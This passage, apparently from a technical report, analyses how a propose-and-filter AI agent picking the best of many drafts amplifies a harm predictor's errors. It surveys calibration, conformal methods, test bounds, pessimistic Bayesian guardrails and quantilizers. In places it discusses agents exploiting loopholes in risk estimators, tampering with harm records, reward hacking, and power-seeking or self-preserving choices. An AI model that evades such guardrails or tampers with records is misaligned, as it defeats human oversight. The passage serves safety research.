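The first step of the proof no longer holds, because the choice doesn't depend on the ratings alone. A winning draft probably skipped the trial run, so learning that a draft won adds information about its risk. If the tested drafts had the higher task scores instead, the winner's risk would fall towards 0.5%, and the 1% rating would be too high. Calibration doesn't determine whether the rating is too low or too high for the winning draft.

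The system already has the missing information, because the task scores perfectly separate tested drafts from untested ones. A predictor that used the score could rate untested drafts at 10.5% and tested ones at 0.5%. The filter would then reject every untested draft, and residual risk would be 0.5% at any N.

### Calibration given everything the selection uses

The proof holds again if the predictor is calibrated given everything the selection uses. For an agent that uses ratings and task scores, 1% of the drafts with a 1% rating must prove harmful at any particular task score. The candidates must still be independent, or the predictor must also take the other candidates into account.

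Limiting residual risk only requires the ratings to be right on average among the actions the agent chooses, which is a weaker condition. But which actions it chooses depends on the number of candidates (N), the selection rule and the actor, so a predictor that meets this condition with 20 candidates may fail it with 100.

*Multicalibration* is a way to seek the stronger condition. It requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it to protect groups of people from discrimination, since a predictor can be calibrated for all loan applicants together but too harsh on one group and too lenient on another. For a harm predictor, the groups could be sets of drafts, such as those with task scores in the top 1% or those that skip a trial run.

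Suppose the candidate actions are independent and the agent chooses the passing candidate with the highest task score. The harm ratings are then right on average for the chosen actions if, for every possible task score, they are right on average among the passing candidates that score above it. This is because a passing candidate's chance of being chosen never falls as its task score rises, so the chosen actions are in effect a weighted mixture of those groups.

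However, selection can magnify small errors. The usual measure of multicalibration error multiplies a group's error by its share of all cases. The untested drafts' ratings are 9.5 percentage points too low, but these drafts make up only 5% of those that pass, so their weighted error is less than half a percentage point. Picking the best of N drafts can multiply a weighted error by up to N. To keep the chosen action's average rating within one percentage point of the truth at N = 20, a developer who relies on this bound needs a weighted error of at most 0.05 percentage points, or ε = 0.0005.

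*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates how many labelled examples this can take. Ordinary calibration needs a number proportional to 1/ε², while multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ in the worst case, once the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.0005, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary calibration needs four million examples and multicalibration needs eight billion. Even estimating the multicalibration error to within ε can take more than √d / (90ε²) examples, where d reflects how complex the collection of groups is, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026). With d = 100 and the same ε, that is about 440,000 examples.

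These are worst-case figures, and a developer who knows which groups matter can manage with far fewer labels. For a small fixed number of groups, the requirement goes back to 1/ε². For example, a developer who already suspects the untested drafts could measure their risk to within one percentage point by labelling about 3,600 of them. Protecting against errors in groups that nobody has thought of takes many more labels.

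### Calibrating for the decision

Another approach requires predictions to be accurate only where they affect what the agent does. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio et al., 2025) gives an example of how predictions that are right on average can still lead to bad choices. One action is always worth 1 and another is always worth 100. The predictor gets the first value exactly right. For the second, it predicts 10,000 one time in 100 and zero otherwise, which averages 100. An agent that follows these predictions chooses the worse action 99% of the time.

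Their remedy is to group cases by which option was chosen and require the predictions to be right on average within each group. Correcting the predictions changes which option wins, so the algorithm repeats the check after every correction until it finds no violations. They prove that choosing the best option by the corrected predictions then does about as well as the best rule, from a list fixed in advance, for choosing by the original predictions. Their theorem covers agents that maximise the predicted quantity. It doesn't directly cover an agent that maximises the task score and uses predicted harm as a limit, though that agent also needs harm predictions that are calibrated on the actions it chooses.

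The number of examples needed again grows with 1/ε³. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues note that testing each rule on the list and keeping the best one needs fewer examples, in proportion to 1/ε². But correcting the predictor improves its predictions and lets the developer keep the same simple selection rule.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a related idea called *decision calibration*. For a specified set of decision makers, it requires the losses they expect from the predictions to equal, on average, the losses they actually incur. In the main experiment, an image classifier with about 90% accuracy gave probabilities for seven skin conditions, and a simulated hospital used these to decide whether to treat each patient. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss, but the two almost matched after decision calibration.

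Decision calibration needs less data than full calibration when the predictor has to distinguish many outcomes. Full calibration over every combination of probabilities can require exponentially more examples as the number of outcomes grows, while decision calibration requires a number that grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and available actions. This difference matters less for a predictor that gives a single probability of harm, since there are only two outcomes, harm or no harm.

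A more serious limit is that Zhao and colleagues assume the decision maker sees only the prediction. They say that rules using other information about the case need tools such as multicalibration. An agent that also looks at task scores is using such a rule. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) lets the probability of choosing an action depend on the context as well as the prediction, so it could cover a rule based on task scores. Both papers' guarantees are averages over many decisions and don't show that any particular action is safe.

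### Proposals that differ from the test data

All of these guarantees depend on the actor's proposals coming from the same distribution as the calibration data. A change in the actor can violate this condition even if the predictor separates harmful drafts from harmless ones as well as before. Suppose 5% of drafts were harmful when developers calibrated the predictor, but half of a new actor's drafts are harmful. If harmful and harmless drafts otherwise look the same as before, the odds of harm at every rating are 19 times higher. A draft rated at 1% now has a 16% chance of causing harm.

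Selection can also push an agent towards the cases where calibration is worst. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses models that predict the results of decisions, such as where to resettle refugees. The paper constructs a case in which a model has a very low average error on past data but a large error for a treatment that people rarely received. The optimizer recommends that treatment because the model overestimates its benefit.

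In that example, the error comes from *regularization*, which keeps a model's estimates stable by pulling them towards a default when data is scarce. This resembles Smith and Winkler's shrinkage, but here the default is wrong for an unusual case. Most actions in a harm predictor's training data are probably harmless, so a regularized predictor may give a low estimate of harm for an action unlike any of them. The filter could then let a harmful action through. Collecting more data of the usual kind wouldn't help much, because the error is systematic.

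A larger N could make this worse. If the actor draws its drafts independently, a set of 100 is more likely than a smaller set to include an unusual draft, even though later drafts are no more unusual on average than earlier ones. If developers instead ask the actor for 100 *different* drafts, the later ones probably become more unusual, so calibration measured on the first few may not hold for the rest.

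Some decision rules allow for imperfect calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) derives the rule with the best worst-case performance given whatever calibration the predictor has. In its experiments, this rule did better than trusting the forecasts when the data shifted in ways that preserved the partial calibration, and only slightly worse when the data didn't shift. The worst-case guarantee doesn't cover shifts that break the partial calibration.

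### How many tests a claim of safety needs

Developers can avoid many of these assumptions by measuring residual risk directly. Suppose they run n independent tests and see no harm. If the true risk per test were p, the chance of seeing no harm would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so any risk above 3/n would have had a more than 95% chance of causing harm in at least one test.

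| Harmless tests in a row | Upper limit on residual risk, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The number of tests needed also grows with the number of decisions the agent will make. To keep the chance of any harm over 1,000 decisions below 5%, the risk per decision has to be about 0.005%, and confirming this takes 60,000 tests without a failure.

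In each test, the agent has to make a complete decision at the real N, and the developers then find out whether the chosen action is harmful. In the example with untested drafts, a developer would measure a risk of about 1% by labelling random passing drafts or by testing the whole agent with a single candidate, but the true risk with 100 passing drafts is 10.4%. Testing at the real N needs more drafts, 30,000 for 300 decisions with 100 candidates each, but the developers only have to label the 300 chosen actions. This takes far less work than multicalibration, though the result covers only one combination of actor, filter, selection rule, N and mix of tasks.

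The tests must also be independent. If 300 tests use only 30 different services, and a hidden fault in a service makes all ten of its tests fail together, the developers have only about 30 independent tests. The upper limit is then about 10% instead of 1%. Some harm, such as a corrupted backup, appears late, so developers must wait long enough to detect it before recording a test as harmless. Tests for harms too serious to risk even once have to run in a simulation, and errors in the simulation can affect the results.

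### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods use examples with known outcomes to provide a statistical guarantee for any predictor, even an uncalibrated one. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) developed a version for choosing a shortlist from a large pool, such as job applicants or possible drugs. This version could also be applied to a harm filter.

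The developers collect past drafts and record which were harmful. Each new draft gets a *p-value*, which is roughly the share of all past drafts that were both harmful and rated at least as low for harm. A small p-value means that harmful drafts seldom look so safe. Testing many drafts gives many chances for a misleadingly small p-value, so a fixed cut-off would produce too many errors, as *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) explains. Jin and Candès instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, whose cut-off depends on how many drafts qualify. With 100 drafts and a target of 5%, the procedure accepts a draft on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0005, but it can accept 40 drafts if all their p-values are at most 0.02.

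The method keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted drafts that are harmful, at or below the target. If the agent picks an accepted draft at random and does nothing when no draft is accepted, this rate equals the residual risk. If it picks the accepted draft with the highest task score, the guarantee no longer limits residual risk, because the top scorer can be harmful even if only two drafts out of 40 are.

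The drawback is that the filter may reject many good drafts. With n past examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so accepting a lone draft out of 100 requires at least 1,999 past examples. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) also notes that the guarantee requires the past and new examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. 100 drafts for one payment service are unlikely to be exchangeable with past drafts from many services, since all 100 share whatever is unusual about that service.

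*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) comes closer to what an agent needs because it develops conformal predictions whose stated reliability holds among the cases a selection rule picks out, not just among all cases.

Another option is *risk control*, which can treat each complete decision as one example. The developers run the agent on n past tasks with the N used in deployment and keep the most lenient threshold for which (harmful choices + 1)/(n + 1) is at or below the target. If tasks are exchangeable and a stricter threshold never adds harm, the average risk on the next task is at most the target. With no harmful choices, a 1% target requires 99 tasks. This is fewer than the 300 tests above because the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of past tasks, rather than with 95% confidence.

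The condition about stricter thresholds can fail when the agent chooses by task score. A stricter threshold might remove the harmless draft with the highest score and leave a harmful one that the predictor missed. Developers can avoid relying on this condition by fixing a short list of thresholds in advance and requiring stronger evidence for each. If n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the risk is about 5.3/n with ten thresholds, instead of 3/n with one.

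### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Nobody can run enough tests to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure directly, so some researchers extrapolate from more common failures. A request can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it doesn't produce one in a given test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for every request in a small set. They then look at how the highest chances rise as the set grows, and extend the trend to the much larger number of requests that a model receives in use.

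To do this, they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). In theory, for many distributions, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

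They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.05 on average, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model only picked between two described actions and didn't carry either out.

Developers could apply this method to a propose-and-filter agent by running the agent many times on each task and estimating how often it chooses a harmful action. They could then use the highest rates to forecast the rate on the worst task among many more. This could give an early warning, but an error of up to a factor of ten is too large for the forecast to replace the limit from direct tests. The measurements also require many runs. When Jones and colleagues had to estimate probabilities by repeated sampling,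 they drew at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 requests.

The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test and assumed that requests in use came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold if people adapt their requests to the model. The method also doesn't predict how the risk changes with N, the number of candidate actions. Raising N can change which action the agent chooses on any task, so a developer who has measured the risk with 20 candidates would have to measure it again before using 100.

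## Can a deliberately pessimistic harm estimate cover every candidate at once?

A pessimistic estimate can cover every candidate at once, but it also rejects many safe actions. The simplest version adds a safety margin to each harm rating and widens it as the number of candidates grows. A more ambitious version takes the highest harm estimate from any plausible theory of how the world works. Under certain assumptions, this estimate is very likely to be high enough for all possible actions together, and therefore for whichever one the agent chooses. Nobody can yet compute it for a realistic agent, and with an approximation, the agent can again end up selecting actions whose harm is underestimated.

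### A margin that grows with N

Suppose the predictor rates the log-odds of harm for each of N drafts, and its errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The system adds a margin to each rating before comparing it with the threshold. A draft whose true risk is above the threshold then passes only if the predictor underestimates that risk by more than the margin. To cover every draft at once, the margin has to be wide enough that probably none of the N errors exceeds it.

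The *union bound* gives a suitable width. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. A single normal error exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/2s²), so the chance that any of N errors does is at most

N × exp(−t²/2s²).

This limit is below 1 only when t is above s√(2 ln N), which is 3.0s for 100 candidates and 4.3s for 10,000. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove that the largest of the N errors is also, on average, no more than s√(2 ln N).

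With 100 independent errors, a margin of exactly that width would still fail about 11% of the time, because at least one error would be larger than 3.0s. To keep the total chance of failure at 1%, the developer can allow each of 100 drafts a 0.01% chance, which requires a margin of 3.7s. The table shows what the developer gives up by using this margin if s is 1 and the threshold is a 1% chance of harm.

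| Candidates covered | Margin | Highest rating that passes | Chance that a draft with a true risk of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.10% | 49% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.025% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 0.009% | 0.7% |

With 100 candidates, the filter rejects 92% of drafts that are ten times safer than they need to be. If the errors are independent and the actor proposes 100 such drafts, at least one almost certainly passes, so the agent can still act. If the drafts are so similar that they all share one error, the filter rejects all of them 92% of the time, and the agent has no action to take. The margin is still valid in that case because the union bound doesn't require independence, but it is wider than necessary, since the largest of 100 identical errors is the same size as any one of them.

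The developer also has to know how large the errors are. For the unfamiliar drafts described earlier, whose errors had a standard deviation of 3, the margin for 100 candidates is three times as wide. A draft then passes only if the predictor rates its risk below about one in seven million. A developer who wants no failures over many decisions must base the margin on the total number of candidates across all of them. With 100 drafts in each of 1,000 decisions, the margin rises to 5.2s.

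Heavy-tailed errors need far wider margins. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of errors whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). Normal errors have θ = 2, and tails are heavy when θ is below 1. The worst of N errors can grow as fast as (ln N)^(1/θ). The table shows how many times wider the margin must be for N candidates than for one, with the total chance of failure still at 1%. It also includes the Cauchy distribution, whose tail is heavier than any in that family.

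| Type of error | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (θ = 2) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Exponential tail (θ = 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Heavy tail (θ = 0.5) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

With Cauchy errors, the margin is so wide that even a very safe draft could pass only if the predictor hugely underestimated its harm. A wider margin therefore doesn't make the filter useful.

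### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take an approach that doesn't involve counting candidates. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world differ but fit the available data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee uses its members' highest prediction of an action's risk, its estimate is at least as high as the correct member's. Averaging the predictions also works if most members agree with the correct one, but the average may be too low if that member alone foresees a disaster.

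Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method weights them. Each theory starts with a *prior* weight, which Bayes' rule updates to a *posterior* weight as data arrives. The weight rises for theories that predicted the data well. The method then ranks the theories from highest posterior weight to lowest. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A smaller α lets in more theories and so makes the estimate more cautious.

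For example, suppose the agent in the payment service considers a repair that touches the database, and four theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backups work | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| The backups are a day old | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| The backups have silently failed | 9% | 9.1% | 6% |
| The repair will trigger a rare database fault | 1% | 1.0% | 10% |

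The weighted average is 0.85%, so a filter that uses it with a 1% threshold passes the repair. With α at 5%, the first three theories are plausible, the estimate is 6%, and the filter rejects the repair. With α at 20%, only the first two are plausible, the estimate is 0.5%, and the filter passes the repair. With α at 0.5%, all four are plausible, and the estimate is 10%.

The theorem specifies how small α must be. Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer accepts. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

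true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any plausible theory,

at all times and for all actions. If the four theories began with equal weights of 25% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 1.25%. At 1.2%, for instance, the estimate for the repair is 6%.

### Why the true theory stays on the list

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. Let w be its current weight and w′ its weight after the next observation, z. Let w(j) be the current weight of theory j, let P(j, z) be the probability that theory j gives to z, and let P(z) be the true probability. By Bayes' rule, 1/w′ is the sum of w(j)P(j, z) over all theories, divided by wP(z). Its average over the possible observations is therefore

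Σ P(z) × [Σ w(j) P(j, z)] / [w P(z)] ≤ 1/w,

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over theories. The two P(z) terms cancel, and what remains of the sums is at most 1. So the quantity 1/w never rises on average, although it can rise in particular cases.

By Ville's inequality (1939), a positive quantity of this kind has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If the price never rises on average, nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. But if the price had more than a δ chance of multiplying by 1/δ, someone could buy at the start, sell at that point, and expect a profit. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. That bound is more than α, and the running total never exceeds 1, so the true theory then always counts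 as plausible, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

As long as misleading data doesn't push the true theory off the list, the estimate is high enough for every action that anyone could propose. This holds however many candidates the actor drafts, and whether the agent picks the safest, the most useful or even the most harmful action that passes the filter. The developer accepts the δ chance of failure once for the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't have to divide it among candidates or decisions. Average calibration is a weaker guarantee, since it allows the harm ratings of the most useful actions to be too low as long as the ratings of other actions make up for it.

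This protection has two limits. First, it covers only information included in the theories. If they leave out whether a draft includes a trial run, an agent that prefers untested drafts could still cause harm more often than estimated. Second, the risk that the threshold permits adds up over time. If every action has an independent 10% chance of harm, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

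The paper also contains two simpler bounds. The first assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The true theory's posterior weight then approaches 100%, and after enough data the system can rely on the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. However, the proof doesn't determine how much data is enough, and the assumption fails when an agent's actions affect what it observes. The second bound needs no list of plausible theories, but it divides the highest such product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.1% and δ is 5%, this multiplies the product by 20,000. A theory with a posterior weight of 1% that predicts a 1% chance of harm then gives a bound of 200%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%.

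### An experiment with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a problem small enough to compute exactly. They used a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten actions was described by ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features were valuable, and an action's average reward was the number of valuable features it had. The reward the agent received varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Any reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. The limit was roughly the average reward of the best action, so that action caused an explosion about half the time.

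The set-up deliberately made the most rewarding actions the most dangerous, as in safety hacking. An episode lasted up to 25 steps. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists, updated the weights after each reward, and chose actions at random, favoring those from which it expected higher rewards. A guardrail removed actions whose estimated chance of explosion was above a threshold, and the episode ended if the guardrail removed all ten actions.

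The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails. The first used the highest estimate among plausible theories. The second used the single-theory bound for independent data, although the data were not independent. The third used the ordinary weighted average. The fourth used the true chance of explosion, to show what a perfect predictor would achieve.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
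|---|---|---|
| True chance of explosion | Near zero with a strict threshold, frequent at 10% | Generally higher than with the weighted average |
| Weighted average | Zero with a strict threshold, frequent with looser ones | Generally lower than with the true chance |
| Plausible theories, α near 0 | Few, even with looser thresholds | Low, because it rejected almost everything |
| Plausible theories, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rejected little | Higher up to a point, then lower at 10% as early deaths cut episodes short |
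| Single-theory bound | Few | Low, much as with α near 0 |

With middling values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. So on this problem, the pessimistic rule had no clear advantage over that average at the settings where it let the agent do much. The theorem's guarantee holds only if α is below 1/1,024, the prior weight of the true list.

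A separate test measured how often the pessimistic estimate exceeded the true chance of explosion when the agent chose actions uniformly at random, with no rejections or deaths. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the frequent overestimates came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. With α at 1, only the most probable theory counts, and it probably tends to put the harm of an unusually dangerous action too close to that of an ordinary one. An average over all actions hides these underestimates, just as average accuracy hides errors in the highest task scores. An agent that seeks high rewards would often choose the actions whose harm is underestimated.

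The experiment always used ten actions, so it doesn't test how the guardrail behaves as the number of actions grows. It mainly shows how much useful work the agent gives up.

### Is the true theory on the list?

The guarantee requires that the true theory is among those considered and starts with some weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique of the paper, argues that if this condition fails, not even an approximate guarantee remains. It also argues that the requirement is circular, because to check it, developers would have to verify that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict harm, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve.

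Bengio and colleagues state their assumption that the true theory is among those the system considers, and they give an example of what can happen when it isn't. If a coin is fair but the system considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, the system's confidence in each theory swings between almost 0% and almost 100% infinitely often. For independent data, they also describe a partial fallback, in which confidence concentrates on the theories closest to the true distribution of observations. This doesn't restore the harm bound, because a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

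One reply is to consider a very large set of theories. In the February 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed representing theories as computer programs of any length, with less prior weight on longer ones. Such a set should include the correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. The theories can also be numbered one by one, which is another condition of the proof.

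This reply makes the assumption much more believable and weakens the charge of circularity, because developers don't have to know the true theory to include it. But it also makes the guardrail more cautious. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior weight, a theory only 100 bits long starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. With δ at 5%, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and any theory with a larger share of the weight can block an action. Data removes theories that make wrong predictions, but it can't remove one that agrees with the truth about everything seen so far and predicts disaster only for untried actions.

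The theories also have to define harm correctly. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system *records* harm. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two theories. If someone tampers with the records, the data starts to favour the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay on the list until the records first become inaccurate. If the correct theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

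### The price in rejected actions

Bengio and colleagues prove that the estimate is rarely too low, but they don't limit how far it can overestimate harm, so a guardrail that rejects everything also satisfies their theorem. They list this overestimation first among their open problems, and note that even with an arbitrarily large dataset, some simple theories that fit the data might treat harmless actions as harmful.

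Their suggested remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, comes from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). In that paper, an agent considers its most probable world-models, enough to cover a set share of its beliefs, such as 95%, and chooses the plan that does best in the worst of them. This agent avoids anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, decide instead. It is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to achieve much more than its own pessimistic plan would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. If it is pessimistic enough, it also very probably never causes a given kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers never specified it as a danger.

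These results also require a true theory on the list, and exact computation is infeasible in general. They describe long-run behavior, and an agent may need a great deal of help before then. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops a related approach in which the agent acts alone in situations close to those it has already asked about and otherwise asks the mentor. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. For the payment service, an engineer might approve the first few database repairs, and the agent would later handle similar ones alone. A mentor reduces overcaution only for the kinds of action the mentor demonstrates, so if an agent drafted 100 unusual repairs, the harm filter would still reject most of them.

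Some overcaution is unavoidable in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some precisely defined policies on what a language model may output, no algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. For such a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and many policies are easy to check. The paper adds that a guardrail that stops every unsafe output could still create risk through what it excludes. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

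### Errors in the pessimistic estimate

The theorem assumes exact posterior weights, which can be computed only for toy problems. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, agreed in an online introduction to the paper that obtaining such a predictor is probably the hard part. He described the aim as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

The plan is to train a neural network to estimate the weights. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, an August 2024 summary of the paper, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the exact weights as computing power grows, without requiring unlimited data. More computing power would then make the system safer, whereas in most accounts of catastrophic AI it increases the danger.

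In his February post, Bengio distinguished three errors that such a network could make. It might give weight to a theory that doesn't deserve it, which mostly makes the guardrail more cautious. It might get the weights slightly wrong, which more training could correct. The serious error is to miss a plausible theory, because that theory may be the only one that predicts the harm. Sampling theories from the network doesn't reveal the omission, since the network almost never produces the missing theory. He suggested searching more widely for theories during training and including all those in the scientific literature, so that the system misses only theories that humans have also missed.

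The guardrail also has to search for the most alarming plausible theory each time it checks an action, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If the search misses the relevant theory for some harmful drafts, the guardrail has a miss rate, like any ordinary filter. An exact estimate would cover all of 100 drafts, but an approximate one gives the agent up to 100 chances to find a gap. The gaps may also be systematic. Bengio and colleagues raise but don't answer the question of how developers could ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

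In their 2026 paper on the disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues recommend margins that allow for approximation error, and prefer that the system abstain when it is very uncertain. Their argument that dangerous predictors are rare doesn't cover ordinary prediction errors. If an agent chooses among N drafts, the margin would have to cover the worst of the network's N errors instead of a typical one, so it would again grow with N. Even that margin might not be enough if the actor had learned where the network's errors were.

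## Which changes to the selection step limit the risk?

An agent can limit amplification by ranking fewer of the actions that pass the filter, or by choosing at random among those with high task scores instead of always taking the top one. Some of these rules keep residual risk within a fixed multiple of contamination, even if the task score favours harmful actions. They make the agent somewhat less useful, and they don't remove harmful actions that have already passed the filter. Removing those requires a further check that doesn't repeat the harm predictor's mistakes.

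### Ranking fewer candidates

The simplest change is to cap N, the number of drafts. In the toy problem from Wachi and colleagues, where harmful drafts had widely varying scores, a cap of 10 would hold the risk near 2%, compared with 69% for 1,000 drafts. But with fewer drafts, the agent misses better ones and more often has none that pass the filter.

Developers can avoid the extra abstentions by letting the actor propose many drafts but ranking only k randomly chosen drafts from those that pass the filter. Each of these k drafts has a probability C (the contamination) of being harmful, so the residual risk is at most k × C. If contamination is 1% and the agent ranks ten drafts, the risk is at most 10%.

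It is hard to know where to set the cap on the number of candidates, N. Huang and colleagues analyzed selection by a learned reward without a filter. They found that the best N grows in proportion to ε^(−2/3), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error, so cutting the error to a tenth raises the best N by a factor of about 4.6. Even with the best N, the output can fall short of a good alternative by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rule has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues add that developers may have no way to know the N beyond which results get worse, especially for each individual request.

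*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the cap from data. It takes a sample of outputs with both learned and true scores, calculates how the average true score of the chosen output changes with N, and looks for where that average stops rising. The paper tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. HedgeTune found the peak in cases where the true score rose and then fell. The best setting was not to select at all when the learned and true scores always conflicted.

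If true quality has at most one turning point as the learned score rises, the curve also has at most one, which makes its peak easy to find. The paper states that the curve has at most one turning point for any true reward, but this is too general. Suppose an output is good if its learned score is between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of choosing a good output is then 21% at N = 1, 26% at N = 2, 12% at N = 10 and 63% at N = 100. A developer who can't be sure that true quality has at most one turning point should measure the curve over the whole range of N. For a filtered agent, the true score would also have to count harm, and a sample may contain too few harmful drafts that pass the filter to show what happens at the highest task scores.

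### Drawing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a rule called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranking them by expected usefulness and picking one at random from the top fraction q. In a propose-and-filter agent, the starting distribution would be the drafts that pass the harm filter.

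An agent can limit the risk by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of drafts that pass the filter, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If 1% of passing drafts are harmful and all of them score in the top tenth, they make up 10% of that tenth. In general, if a fraction C of passing drafts is harmful and the agent picks from the top fraction q, the residual risk is at most C/q for any number of candidates.

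In the payment example, two of the 40 passing drafts are harmful, including the top-scoring one, which switches off the fraud checks. An agent that draws at random from the top 10% (four drafts) picks that one 25% of the time, and an agent that draws from the top half picks it 5% of the time. If the other harmful draft also scores high enough to be in the group, the total risk is 50% for the top 10% and 10% for the top half, which are the limits C/q gives for 5% contamination.

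The table compares rules when contamination is 1% and many independent drafts are available. In the worst case, every harmful draft outscores every harmless one.

| Rule for choosing among passing drafts | Worst-case residual risk | Average percentile of the chosen draft's task score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 50 |
| Higher of 2 | 2.0% | 67 |
| Random from the top half | 2% | 75 |
| Highest of 10 | 9.6% | 91 |
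| Random from the top 10% | 10% | 95 |
| Highest of 100 | 63% | 99 |

For about the same worst-case risk, the quantilizer chooses drafts with higher task scores than a cap does. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among rules that limit risk in this way. Drawing from the top 10% instead of taking the highest of 100 lowers the average percentile only from 99 to 95, but the loss in usefulness depends on the task. If only one passing draft in 200 properly closes the security hole, an agent that draws from the top 10% picks such a draft 5% of the time.

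MIRI lists two weaknesses of quantilizers. First, the guarantee depends heavily on the starting distribution, so a quantilizer helps little if many of the actions that the actor proposes and the filter passes are harmful. Second, the guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose a sequence of ten steps is harmful only as a whole, and an agent choosing at random would produce it once in a million tries. Choosing at random from the top-ranked half of actions at each step could make that sequence 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely, which raises the risk to 0.1%. With the top tenth, the factor is ten billion, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

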